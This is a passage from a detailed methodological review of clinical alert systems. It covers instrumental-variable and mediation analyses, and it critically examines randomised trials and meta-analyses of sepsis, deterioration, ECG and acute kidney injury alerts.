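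Marafino and colleagues' fuzzy analysis is the closest published example for a clinical risk score, although it examines enrolment by a case manager instead of review. Case managers reached and enrolled 35.7% of flagged patients with tracking data. Clinicians could also refer patients below the threshold, but referred only 1.3% of them. Adjusting for incomplete enrolment and these referrals raised the estimated reduction in readmissions from 2.7 to 3.8 percentage points.

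That increase is hard to reconcile with the enrolment figures. Dividing 2.7 by 0.357 gives 7.6, while an estimate of 3.8 would mean that crossing the threshold raised participation by about 71 percentage points. Dividing the plain estimate for deaths by a fraction would make it larger, but the fuzzy estimate is slightly smaller. The two analyses probably used different patients or different models, since Kaiser had tracking data only from July 2017. The main text doesn't report the jump in participation, so readers can't check this.

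The programme may also have affected patients before anyone telephoned them. Flagged patients' hospital stays shortened by about 12 hours relative to the change among other patients. If the programme caused this, part of its effect on readmissions may not have come through enrolment. Length of stay is also one of the five inputs to the risk score, so earlier discharge could have moved some patients across the threshold.

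The third condition is easier to defend for some other uses of AI. *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (2026) uses a government's random assignment as an instrument for whether health facilities followed a model's recommendations. A supply recommendation that nobody follows is unlikely to change how much medicine patients use. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) randomised patients' access to a chatbot, which only 17.1% of them used. The estimated effects of using it were about five times as large as the effects of being offered it, so even a small effect of the offer itself, apart from any use of the chatbot, would greatly distort the estimates.

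### Reviewers as instruments

Researchers could also look for an instrument that changes the review while leaving the alert on for everybody, such as differences in how readily reviewers act. Suppose one nurse escalates 60% of alerts and another 40%, and each alert goes to whichever nurse happens to be on duty. If mortality is 17.0% among the first nurse's patients and 17.4% among the second's, dividing the 0.4-point difference in mortality by the 20-point difference in escalation gives 2 deaths prevented per 100 extra escalations. Because all of these patients had an alert and a review, this estimates the effect of the reviewer's decision, not the effect of having a reviewer.

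The patients must reach the two nurses more or less at random. A nurse who works mostly nights will have different patients and fewer doctors to call. *Bridging preference-based instrumental variable studies and cluster-randomized encouragement experiments* warns that a physician's preference may be correlated with patient volume and the institution's policies, which can also affect outcomes. A nurse who escalates more alerts may also be better at explaining them to the doctor, and the calculation would then attribute the effect of her explanations to the extra escalations.

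### Mediation analysis

Mediation analysis allows for the alert to affect patients both through review and in other ways, and tries to measure each effect. In the hypothetical hospital where 1,000 alerts saved 10 lives, it should attribute 6 of those lives to review and 4 to doctors who reacted on their own.

Write R(0) for whether staff would review a patient without an alert and R(1) for whether they would do so with one. The effect of the alert then has two parts:

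- The direct effect is Y(1, R(0)) − Y(0, R(0)). The alert goes on, but the patient gets only the review she would have had without it.
- The indirect effect is Y(1, R(1)) − Y(1, R(0)). The alert stays on, and review changes from what it would have been without the alert to what it is with it.

The direct and indirect effects of an alert add up to its total effect. Separating them requires Y(1, R(0)), the outcome a patient would have with an alert but with the review status they would have had without one. Nobody can observe this outcome for a patient whom staff review only because of the alert, so researchers must estimate it from other patients who had an alert and no review. This can bias the estimate, because patients who get reviewed may differ from those who don't.

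Randomising the alert doesn't solve this. Suppose a trial assigns 1,000 patients to an alert and 1,000 to no alert, and that neither the alert nor the review helps anybody. In each arm, half of the patients are very ill and 30% of them die, while 10% of the others die. Both arms therefore have 200 deaths. Nobody reviews patients in the arm without alerts. In the other arm, staff mostly review the very ill:

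| Alert arm (invented) | Reviewed | Not reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Very ill | 120 deaths in 400 | 30 deaths in 100 |
| Less ill | 20 deaths in 200 | 30 deaths in 300 |
| Total | 140 deaths in 600 (23.3%) | 60 deaths in 400 (15%) |

An analyst who doesn't know how ill the patients were would see 15% mortality among unreviewed patients with an alert and 20% among patients without one. She would conclude that the alert directly prevents 5 deaths per 100 patients, and that review raises mortality by 8.3 percentage points among the 60% who get it, causing 5 extra deaths per 100. Both conclusions are false, but the errors cancel, so the trial's overall result is still correct.

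The same problem occurs in drug and surgical trials. Angrist, Ferman and colleagues (2025), in *Instrumental Variables with Time-Varying Exposure*, examine a heart disease trial in which many patients assigned to an invasive procedure never had it and many assigned to the other group did have it. Comparing patients by the treatment they received introduced selection bias, even though assignment was random.

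Adjusting for illness would be enough in the invented trial because illness is the only confounder. In a real trial, researchers would have to record everything that influences both review and survival, including how the patient looked to the nurse. Even then, the usual formulas for direct and indirect effects don't work if the alert itself changes one of these factors. For example, an alert might prompt a nurse to repeat the vital signs, and the new readings might affect both whether a reviewer opens the chart and how soon the doctor acts.

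An instrumental-variable analysis can estimate the effect of review even when some reasons for review are unrecorded, but it assumes that the alert affects outcomes only through review. Mediation analysis allows the alert to affect outcomes in other ways, but it requires the reasons for review to be recorded. Randomising the alert alone can't ensure that both assumptions hold.

No published study appears to have used an alert threshold or an instrument to separate the effect of reviewing a clinical alert from the effect of the alert itself. The closest mediation result concerns a clinic programme called Low Risk Express Care. According to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, Tran and colleagues estimated that survival was highest when the programme was available and patients enrolled, and that making it available without enrolling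 them was slightly harmful. The equivalent for alerts would be the effect on patients of an alert that nobody reviews.

In *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Stanford researchers Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues planned a mixed-methods study of the same deterioration programme, including how features of the work system might mediate its results. Such a study can identify what staff think made the difference, such as the nurse and physician meeting sooner, but measuring how many escalations each feature prevented would require a separate comparison.

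## Randomised trials of sepsis alerts

Random assignment removes the need to assume that patients with and without an alert would otherwise have done equally well. If a computer chooses at random which patients' alerts staff will see, the choice can't depend on how ill a patient looks, whether a doctor already suspects sepsis or how many nurses are on duty. The groups can still differ by chance, but the margin of error accounts for this and shrinks as the trial grows. Researchers keep this advantage only if they analyse all patients in the groups they were assigned to, including patients whose alerts nobody opened.

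*Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* explains that trials that randomise an alert test the model together with its workflow, including who receives the output and what it prompts them to do. If the alert gives a nurse a task that nobody has in the control group, the trial estimates the combined effect of the alert and the task, and can't separate the two.

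### Patients, shifts or wards

Trials that randomise individual patients need the smallest sample, but the same staff then treat both groups. Nurses who have handled alerts may start to notice sepsis sooner in patients who have no alert. If the alert brings antibiotics forward by 60 minutes, and what staff learn from it brings them forward by 20 minutes in the control group, the measured gain will be 40 minutes. This spillover usually makes the benefit look smaller, but the benefit can look larger than it is if staff neglect control patients while they answer alerts.

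Researchers can reduce spillover by randomising whole wards, shifts or weeks, which they call clusters. They lose precision, because patients on the same ward share staff and tend to have similar outcomes. The design effect estimates how many times more patients the trial needs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of patients per cluster, and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are, from 0 (no more alike than those of patients in different clusters) to 1 (identical). With 51 patients per ward and a ρ of 0.02, the design effect is 2, so 1,000 patients provide about as much information as 500 individually randomised patients.

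Some trials randomise sepsis alerts without testing whether they help patients. *Testing modes of computerized sepsis alert notification delivery systems* compared randomly assigned ways of delivering alerts to clinicians at a Mayo Clinic intensive care unit in Florida and had no group without alerts. *Early prediction of sepsis in intensive care patients* (Sjövall and Persson, 2022) randomised 305 patients in a Swedish unit to visible or hidden alerts, mainly to measure the model's accuracy. Hiding alerts makes accuracy easier to measure because staff who respond to a visible alert may prevent the predicted sepsis, making a correct alert look false.

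### A telephone call to the charge nurse

One of the smallest trials had the most striking result. Shimabukuro and colleagues ran it in two intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, over the winter of 2016–17. All 142 patients had the hospital's existing rule-based sepsis alert. For 67 of them, a machine-learning model also calculated a risk score from 0 to 100, and the charge nurse received a telephone call if the score passed 80. The call included no advice on treatment. The nurse followed the hospital's usual procedure of examining the patient for signs of infection and involving a physician if she suspected severe sepsis.

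Both groups used the same review procedure, so this trial comes closer than most to measuring the effect of the alert itself. It tested the effect of adding a second, earlier alert in a hospital that already had one alert and people to check it.

Six of the 67 patients with the new alert died (9.0%), compared with 16 of the other 75 (21.3%). The average hospital stay was 10.3 days with the alert and 13.0 days without it. A telephone call is unlikely to produce a 58% relative reduction in deaths. The p-values also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the researchers used one-sided tests, which test only for a benefit and halve the p-value. A conventional two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08 for length of stay, the main outcome, which is not significant. The difference in deaths would still be significant, but not if one more patient in the alert group had died.

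Patients with the new alert also received antibiotics 2.76 hours sooner on average. That comparison covers only the 31 and 39 patients who received any antibiotics, not the full randomised groups. Four control patients and one patient with the new alert had septic shock. The researchers suggest that early treatment prevented shock, but the control group may have been sicker from the start.

*Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) pooled six trials, including two earlier ones in intensive care. Hooper and colleagues tested a rule-based alert to physicians in 442 patients, and Semler and colleagues tested an electronic sepsis tool for resident physicians and nurse practitioners in 407. Neither trial showed a clear improvement in how quickly patients were treated, and clinicians made little use of Semler's tool. Alerts may help less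 in intensive care, where staff already watch patients closely.

### Text pages at Stanford

In *Electronic health record-based clinical decision support alert for severe sepsis*, Downing, Rolnick and colleagues (2019) randomised 1,123 ward patients at Stanford Hospital. The alert used fixed rules that combined signs of inflammation, suspected infection and organ dysfunction. It was sent by text page to "crisis nurses", who had intensive care training and circulated through the hospital helping with deteriorating patients. The page also went to the medical team if one was treating the patient. Unlike a pop-up, a page could reach staff who weren't logged in to the record.

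The hospital sent the alert directly to people with the skill and time to respond, but Downing and colleagues found no significant improvement in several measures of sepsis treatment. The main outcome was an antibiotic order within three hours of the alert, according to a copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah. The two groups also had similar rates of death in hospital within 30 days, transfer to intensive care and treatment with a large volume of fluid.

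One likely reason is that the alert's rules required a suspected infection, so somebody had probably already begun to act by the time it went off. Spillover may also have hidden a small benefit, since the same nurses and doctors looked after both groups.

### Faster antibiotics in emergency departments

Tarabichi and colleagues' trial at an American hospital had a better result. They randomised 598 emergency patients whose scores triggered a warning. In the alert group, the software notified the treating clinician and a pharmacist, who can prompt the clinician to order the antibiotic and help get it to the patient. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) report in their review, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, that these patients received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours in the control group.

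Patients in the alert group also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (24.1 days versus 22.5). This measure combines survival with length of stay, so it can improve without any fall in deaths. The trial can't separate the clinician's effect from the pharmacist's, because the software notified both about the same patients.

A hospital in Thailand tested a machine-learning alert for emergency staff in a cluster-randomised trial, apparently with whole shifts as the clusters. With the alert, 68.4% of patients received antibiotics within an hour of triage, compared with 60.1% without it. Within three hours, the difference was 5.5 percentage points. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues, 2025) rounds the one-hour figures to 68% and 60%.

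The analysis covered 256 patients with the alert and 318 without it. A simple calculation from these numbers gives an interval of about 0.5 to 16 percentage points for the one-hour difference. This calculation ignores the clustering, and a design effect of only 1.13 would widen the interval enough to include zero. The trial was also far too small to detect a realistic change in deaths.

Taj and colleagues searched five databases up to the end of May 2026, and these were the only two randomised trials of AI-based sepsis alerts they included. Their review excluded intensive care units and rule-based alerts, and therefore the San Francisco and Stanford trials.

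### Reminders about unfinished bundles

*Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* (2024) tested a reminder sent after a clinician had reviewed an initial alert. For a year from December 2020, clinicians at one hospital saw an alert when a patient met sepsis criteria. Patients entered the trial only if a clinician responded that sepsis was likely. If part of the three-hour sepsis bundle was still missing within an hour of its deadline, the software generated a reminder page. The hospital sent these pages to the responsible clinicians in alternate weeks and withheld them in the others.

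Of 3,269 patients in the trial, 1,377 had care that was late enough to generate a reminder:

| | Reminder sent (670 patients) | Reminder withheld (707 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians ordered the full bundle on time | 29.6% | 21.1% |
| Patient received the full bundle on time | 22.7% | 17.1% |
| Died within 28 days | 8.4% | 8.3% |
| Clinicians stopped antibiotics within 48 hours | 35.1% | 33.4% |
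| No culture grew a pathogen | 69.0% | 68.2% |

Weekly alternation is weaker than true randomisation because staff can work out which kind of week it is and may confirm alerts differently. The groups were similar in size, so there is little sign that this happened. Clinicians had already seen and confirmed an alert for every patient in the trial, so the difference between the groups measures the effect of the reminder, not of the original alert or its review.

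The reminders improved care slightly. About 38 more patients received the full bundle on time than would have without them. If receiving it on time lowered these patients' risk of death from 8% to 6%, it would have prevented less than one death. The researchers acknowledge that the trial was too small to detect an effect on deaths, so the equal death rates are not evidence that the bundle doesn't work.

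### Why faster antibiotics may not reduce deaths

Sepsis alerts often save too little time to make a measurable difference to mortality. In New York, each hour of delay in treatment was associated with 4% higher odds of death. If the delay caused that increase, the 42 minutes saved in Tarabichi and colleagues' trial would lower the odds by about 3%. For patients with a 10% risk of death, that would prevent about one death per 400 patients. A trial would need about 230,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect.

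Patients treated sooner because of an alert may also have little to gain. Speed probably matters most in septic shock, which staff often recognise without an alert, so alerts may mainly speed up treatment for patients with milder infections or none. In the reminder trial, clinicians had judged sepsis likely in every patient, yet they stopped antibiotics within two days for about a third. Cultures grew no pathogen in more than two-thirds of patients. A negative culture doesn't rule out a bacterial infection, particularly if the patient has already had antibiotics, but these figures suggest that many patients didn't need the full treatment.

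The San Francisco researchers reported no adverse events and reasoned that a false alarm could not directly harm a patient because it only made extra work for staff. That is true only if the reviewer recognises the false alarm. Otherwise, the patient may receive unnecessary antibiotics and a large volume of unnecessary fluid, and face the risks of antibiotics without the benefit.

### SCREEN and the stepped-wedge design

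SCREEN, which JAMA published in print in 2025, is by far the largest of these trials. It followed 60,055 patients on the wards of five Saudi hospitals from October 2019 to July 2021, according to Critical Care Reviews. The software used qSOFA, a score based on fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. If a patient had two of these signs within 12 hours, the nurse and physician saw an alert that led them through a bedside assessment and suggested steps such as a lactate test, cultures, fluids and antibiotics. During the control periods, the software applied the same rule but did not show staff the alerts.

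The trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021), describes a stepped-wedge design. All wards began with silent alerts. The researchers randomly divided the wards into nine groups and made the alerts visible to one group after another until every ward had them. This design suits hospitals that want the alert everywhere but can train only a few wards at a time. But as in Kaiser's rollout, patients with the alert come from a later period, on average, than patients without it.

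In this invented example, the alert prevents a fifth of deaths, but an epidemic is making patients sicker. Each ward treats 1,000 patients per period:

| Invented deaths | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward A, alert from period 2 | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| Ward B, alert from period 3 | 20 | 25 | 24 |

Across all periods, 68 of the 3,000 patients with the alert die, as do 65 of the 3,000 without it, so the alert looks useless. In period 2, when only ward A has the alert, there are 20 deaths with it and 25 without it, which is the correct reduction of a fifth. The analysis of a stepped-wedge trial must therefore account for calendar time.

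In the SCREEN trial, 3.2% of patients with visible alerts and 3.1% of patients with silent ones died in hospital within 90 days. Visible alerts showed a benefit only after the researchers adjusted for time and for differences between wards, which gave a relative risk of death of 0.85 (0.77 to 0.93).

Adjustment was justified because 11.8% of the patients with visible alerts had COVID-19 at admission, compared with 5.2% of the others, and more of them had weakened immune systems (22.7% against 15.8%). But a standard adjustment for time assumes that, without the alert, outcomes would have changed in the same way on every ward. Some wards became intensive care units for part of the trial, and the researchers excluded their data from those months. If the pandemic affected wards that were still waiting for the alert more than the others, the alert's estimated effect would include that difference.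 Randomising the order in which the groups received the alert makes this less likely, but with only nine groups it could still happen.

The size of the effect also raises questions. The researchers estimated that the alerts prevented one death per 206 patients screened, or about 143 deaths in all. In the group with visible alerts, 4,299 patients met the alert criteria, so the estimate equals about one death prevented for every 30 patients flagged. Kaiser's estimate was similar, at one for every 26 alerts.

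Yet the measured changes in care were modest. Among flagged patients, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours, against 6.8% when the alerts were silent, and 80.8% started new antibiotics during their ward stay, against 72.2%. That is roughly 330 more patients given early fluids and 370 more given new antibiotics. If the benefit came only from these extra treatments, they would have had to save a very large share of the people who received them. Some patients may instead have had the same treatment sooner, or nurses may have watched them more closely. The true effect may also be smaller than the estimate. At the low end of the interval, one death prevented per 425 patients screened, the alerts would have prevented about 69 deaths.

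Spillover probably had the opposite effect, making a real benefit look smaller. Nurses acknowledged alerts for 73.4% of flagged patients in the visible group, but also for 12.2% in the silent group. Some patients moved to wards where alerts were already on, and the researchers analysed everyone according to their first ward.

SCREEN also measured possible harms:

| Outcome | Visible alerts | Silent alerts | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
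|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency call for cardiac arrest or similar collapse | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 (1.02 to 1.50) |
| New dialysis or other kidney replacement | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 (1.11 to 1.31) |
| New *Clostridioides difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 (1.03 to 1.65) |
| New multidrug-resistant organism | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.88 (0.78 to 0.99) |

Antibiotics can bring on *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection, so its increase fits the rise in antibiotic use among flagged patients. The fall in resistant organisms doesn't fit that rise, and across all patients, days without antibiotics were almost the same in both groups. The increases in dialysis and emergency calls may be effects of the pandemic that the adjustment failed to remove. If so, the fall in deaths is also less certain, because it comes from the same kind of adjustment.

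The visible alert came with the bedside assessment and the treatment prompts, so the result, whatever its true size, is their combined effect. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* also covers a stepped-wedge trial by Scott and colleagues, in which showing staff an alert for septic shock had no detectable effect (adjusted odds ratio 1.07).

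### What the pooled estimates combine

The most favourable meta-analysis of sepsis alerts, by Zhang and colleagues, combined 36 studies and found a relative risk of death of 0.71 (0.62 to 0.81). Only six of the studies were randomised. Those six had about 2,900 patients in total, a twentieth as many as SCREEN, which came too late to be included.

| Studies pooled | Relative risk of death (95% interval) |
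|---|---|
| 6 randomised trials | 0.85 (0.61 to 1.17) |
| 30 non-randomised studies | 0.69 (0.59 to 0.80) |
| Both, by Bayesian analysis | 0.71 (0.62 to 0.81) |

Zhang and colleagues used a Bayesian analysis, which starts with an estimate of the effect, called the prior, and updates it with new data. Their prior was the non-randomised result, which they updated with the trials. The analysis weights each source by its precision, and the published intervals imply weights of about 82% for the non-randomised studies and 18% for the trials. Averaging the two results on a logarithmic scale with those weights gives 0.72, almost exactly the published pooled estimate, which therefore mostly reflects the non-randomised studies.

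Zhang and colleagues used a method that pulls the trials' result towards those of the non-randomised studies. They suggest that it partly overcomes the bias in those studies, but it brings that bias into the trials' result. Many of the non-randomised studies compared patients before and after a hospital introduced an alert, so the benefits they attribute to the alert may reflect falling death rates and newly diagnosed mild cases. Their results also varied far more than chance would explain. The trials alone are compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or some harm. SCREEN later produced the same central estimate of 0.85 with a much narrower interval, though only after adjustment.

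Even the six trials don't all test the same thing. One, by Downey and colleagues, compared continuous monitoring through a wearable patch with ordinary checks of vital signs on surgical wards. The review's finding that machine-learning alerts reduce deaths more than rule-based ones (0.56 against 0.73) is no better supported. It rests on four machine-learning studies, only one of which, the San Francisco trial, was randomised. The review also classes Tarabichi and colleagues' alert as rule-based, although it used a statistical model and Taj and colleagues count it as machine learning.

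*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 22 studies, one of them randomised, and found a relative risk of death of 0.81 (0.71 to 0.91). Ten of the alert systems weren't electronic and relied on methods such as staff announcing a suspected case over loudspeakers. Mortality was significantly lower with electronic alerts (0.78) but not with the others (0.86). Kim and colleagues treat this as a point in favour of electronic alerts, but the intervals overlap so much that chance could easily explain the difference. The review's main results table misprints the overall relative risk as 0.71.

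An older review, *Digital Alerting and Outcomes in Patients With Sepsis* (Joshi, Ashrafian and colleagues, 2019), reached a different conclusion. It pooled only before-and-after studies and found shorter hospital stays but no significant change in deaths or in time to antibiotics. Taj and colleagues decided against pooling. The two sepsis mortality estimates in their review came from TREWS and COMPOSER, and averaging them would combine a comparison of clinicians' responses with a comparison against a forecast. They suggest pooling only once at least three randomised trials of similar systems have reported the same outcome.

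None of these meta-analyses groups its results by whether a nurse, physician or pharmacist answered the alert. Joshi and colleagues note that most of the alerts in the studies they reviewed went to nurses. Zhang and colleagues list recipients by study, but their list would be a poor basis for comparing mortality. It omits the recipient for five of the 36 studies, gives a physician as the recipient in the San Francisco trial, where the charge nurse took the call, and includes only the pharmacist for Tarabichi and colleagues' trial. Even with an accurate list, differences in patients, staffing and models would confound the comparison.

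## Randomised trials of alerts for other conditions

The sepsis bundle lists the steps that usually follow an alert, but alerts for other conditions often come without such a list. Staff who are alerted that a patient may die within three months, or that her kidneys are failing, must find the cause and decide whether anything can be done about it. If nothing can usually be done, even a very accurate alert should make little difference. Randomised trials outside sepsis roughly test this idea, because they differed in who received the alerts and what those people were asked to do.

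### Alerts that led to more intensive care

A trial in Taiwan found fewer deaths when physicians received warnings from a model that reads electrocardiograms. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, studied 39 physicians and 15,965 hospital patients. In the intervention group, physicians received the model's report and a warning message if the patient's predicted risk of death exceeded the 95th percentile of an earlier reference population. About 10% of emergency and ward patients exceeded this threshold.

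Within 90 days, 3.6% of the intervention group and 4.3% of the control group died. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death over time, was 0.83 (0.70 to 0.99). Among patients with high-risk tracings, it was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90). This subgroup result is more trustworthy than most because the researchers planned the analysis in advance, and because only these patients could set off a warning, so any benefit from the alert should appear among them.

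The warned physicians gave these patients more intensive care than similar patients in the control group received. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully explain how this reduced deaths. The reduction in deaths from heart disease among high-risk patients looks implausibly large, at about 90%. In the intervention group, 0.2% of these patients died of heart disease, compared with 2.4% in the control group. If the groups were equal in size and a tenth of each had high-risk tracings, that is about 2 deaths compared with 19. The researchers also did not adjust for testing several causes of death.

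On the same assumptions, the trial's overall difference was about 56 deaths, so heart deaths among high-risk patients account for less than a third of it. The model also predicted deaths from cancer and sepsis in the control group. A physician can treat sepsis, but often can't do much about a cancer likely to kill the patient within three months.

The warnings went to physicians, who could order tests and treatment without having to persuade anyone else. The trial measured the combined effect of the warnings and the physicians' responses. Lin and colleagues disclose that 13 of the researchers may profit if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system use the algorithm.

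An American trial of a system called CONCERN also found fewer deaths and more use of intensive care, although it didn't require staff to respond in any particular way. The results appeared first in a preprint, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, and then in Nature Medicine in 2025. CONCERN estimates the risk of deterioration from how nurses keep records. A nurse who notices that a patient looks paler, or takes longer to recover after being turned in bed, tends to check him more often and write more notes than the rules require. The model detects these patterns and every hour colours an icon green, yellow or red on the patient list, which nurses and doctors can all see.

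With CONCERN, part of the human review therefore happens before the alert. A nurse has already judged that something may be wrong, and the icon shows her concern to colleagues, including those who can order treatment. CONCERN's score reflects nurses' worry, which the Brisbane doctors gave more weight than a score.

The researchers randomly assigned 74 units in four hospitals, including intensive care units, to show the icon or not for a year. The hospitals kept the same rules for escalating care in both groups and nobody got a new job, so the trial comes close to measuring the alert effect. The model performed its calculations for 60,893 hospital stays:

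| First event during the stay | Icon shown (33,024 stays) | Icon not shown (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.93 (0.86 to 0.99) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.43) |

Average stays were also shorter, at 6.6 days against 7.2. The preprint calls this an 11.2% reduction, but its own figures imply 8.6%.

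NEJM Journal Watch reports death rates of 0.55% with the icon and 0.95% without it, or one death prevented for every 250 patients. These raw rates exaggerate the benefit, because the group without the icon had 12 intensive care units and the group with it had nine. The hazard ratio accounts for time in intensive care and implies about one death prevented for every 330 patients.

### What counts as a death or a deterioration

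The CONCERN table counts only each patient's first event, so a patient who moved to intensive care unexpectedly and died there a week later appears as a transfer, not as a death. The adjusted hazard ratios imply that the icon led to about 100 fewer first-event deaths and about 100 more transfers. If the additional transfers were patients who would otherwise have died on the ward, the icon could have prevented about 100 deaths or only changed where those patients died, depending on how many survived intensive care. A count of all hospital deaths in each group, whatever the patient's first event, would largely show how many deaths the icon prevented.

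Rossetti and colleagues also excluded patients who had a do-not-resuscitate or comfort-care order before any of these events. This is reasonable if the icon does not influence such orders, but a red icon might prompt a doctor to discuss one with a dying patient. If the patient then agreed to an order, they would be excluded from the analysis, and the death rate in the icon group would fall even if nobody lived longer.

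A trial in Virginia treated intensive care transfers in the opposite way, counting an emergency transfer as clinical deterioration. The main outcome in *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2021) was the number of hours without deterioration during the first 21 days. In the protocol's example, a patient who transfers in hour 26 scores 25 hours, and one who goes home without an event scores the maximum of 504.

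If a trial counts transfers to intensive care as failures, an alert that gets patients there sooner could look harmful even if it saves lives. CONCERN might have done badly on this measure, since it increased unplanned transfers by a quarter. The measure makes sense only if the alert is supposed to prevent transfers by prompting earlier treatment on the ward.

### Displayed scores with no required response

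PM-IMPACCT took place on an 85-bed floor for cardiology and heart surgery patients at the University of Virginia. A system called CoMET combined heart monitoring, vital signs and laboratory results into a risk score, which it updated every 15 minutes. Every two months, the researchers randomly chose which groups of rooms would display the scores. They planned to do this for 20 months and expected about 10,400 admissions.

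Nurses looked at the score when they took vital signs. If it rose by two or more within three hours, the guidelines suggested examining the patient and considering a call to the nurse practitioner or resident physician. Nurses did not have to respond. The researchers expected a nurse to see a rise this large only about once every three shifts, so alert fatigue should not have been a serious problem.

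The results appeared in *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026). *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial's intervention as a passive display that failed to improve patient outcomes.

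Passivity does not fully explain the results, because staff had more to do in PM-IMPACCT than in CONCERN. PM-IMPACCT included a suggested bedside assessment, and research coordinators joined ward rounds to show and discuss the scores. CONCERN displayed an icon and left the existing rules unchanged.

The two trials differed in other ways that may matter more. Many cardiology patients already wear continuous heart monitors, so their nurses may learn less from an extra score. CoMET also drew heavily on those monitors, while CONCERN provided information that doctors might not otherwise have had about nurses' concern. Spillover was also likely in Virginia, because rooms with and without scores were on the same floor and could change groups every two months.

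A displayed score can help if staff know what to do about it. Keim-Malpass and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which showing staff a score based on heart-rate patterns reduced mortality by 20% among more than 3,000 very small premature babies. That score warned of sepsis, and a doctor who suspects sepsis in a premature baby can take cultures and start antibiotics at once. A rising CoMET score in an adult may mean bleeding, infection or failing lungs, and the nurse has to find out which before anybody can treat it.

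### Kidney alerts and the lack of a specific treatment

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. It affects up to 18% of general hospital patients and more than half of those in intensive care, according to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*. The alerts in these trials use simple rules to flag a rise in creatinine, so they detect injuries that have already begun rather than predict them. No drug repairs the kidney, so doctors look for the cause, stop drugs that may be worsening the injury, correct the patient's fluids and use dialysis if the kidneys fail.

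The first randomised trial of an alert for acute kidney injury, published by Wilson and colleagues in 2015, assigned 1,201 patients at the University of Pennsylvania to the alert and 1,192 to usual care. According to *A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury*, the software paged the patient's clinician and a pharmacist, with a link to treatment guidelines. The odds ratio was 1.16 for death (0.81 to 1.68) and 1.25 for dialysis (0.90 to 1.74), so the trial found no benefit and could not rule out some harm.

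The alert also left care almost unchanged. *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, a review for children's kidney specialists, reports no difference in consultations with kidney specialists, prescriptions of drugs that can damage the kidneys, or the number of creatinine tests. Existing staff received the page and had no new duty, so this was a fairly direct test of the alert effect. Because care barely changed, the lack of effect on patient outcomes is unsurprising.

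Other kidney alerts have changed care. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with a total of 41,837 patients. Alerts were associated with more specialist consultations, more dialysis and less use of anti-inflammatory painkillers after the kidney injury. Fewer injuries got worse, but deaths did not fall. Clinicians' failure to respond to alerts therefore can't fully explain why deaths did not fall. The responses may do too little for most patients, or help some and harm others.

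One proposed remedy is to send the alert with a care bundle. *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle* reports lower mortality after a South American teaching hospital introduced both. However, more patients in the later period had kidney injury that never progressed beyond the mildest stage, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have contributed to the lower mortality. The study was also not randomised. Seven of the ten non-randomised studies of kidney alerts cited in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reported better patient outcomes, but the three earlier randomised trials were much less encouraging. The later Kidney Action Team trial randomised specialist recommendations to test whether more specific advice would help.

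### Higher mortality at non-teaching hospitals

The most worrying result comes from a larger trial of a kidney alert at six American hospitals, which Wilson and colleagues published in the BMJ in 2021. Results varied considerably between the hospitals, and at the non-teaching ones, more patients died with the alert than with usual care.

This is a subgroup result, so chance is a serious possibility. If an alert has no effect anywhere and researchers test six hospitals separately at the usual 5% level, they have about a 26% chance of finding at least one significant difference. Wilson and colleagues' 2015 trial also found a possible harm, an increase in dialysis among patients on surgical wards, but that was a subgroup result too. The two findings do not confirm each other, because one concerns deaths at certain hospitals and the other concerns dialysis on certain wards.

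Random assignment makes confounding an unlikely explanation for the difference in deaths within the non-teaching hospitals. But teaching status was not random, so even if the harm was real, the cause might have been the hospitals' size, staffing, patients or something else.

Any harm from a kidney alert must come from how people respond to it. A doctor might give fluids to a patient whose heart can't cope with them, or stop a drug whose benefit to the patient outweighs its risk to her kidneys. A specialist might catch the mistake, and a teaching hospital is more likely to have one nearby, along with resident physicians who can recheck the patient overnight. This explanation is speculative, but as with false sepsis alarms, leaving the final decision to a clinician doesn't make an alert harmless.

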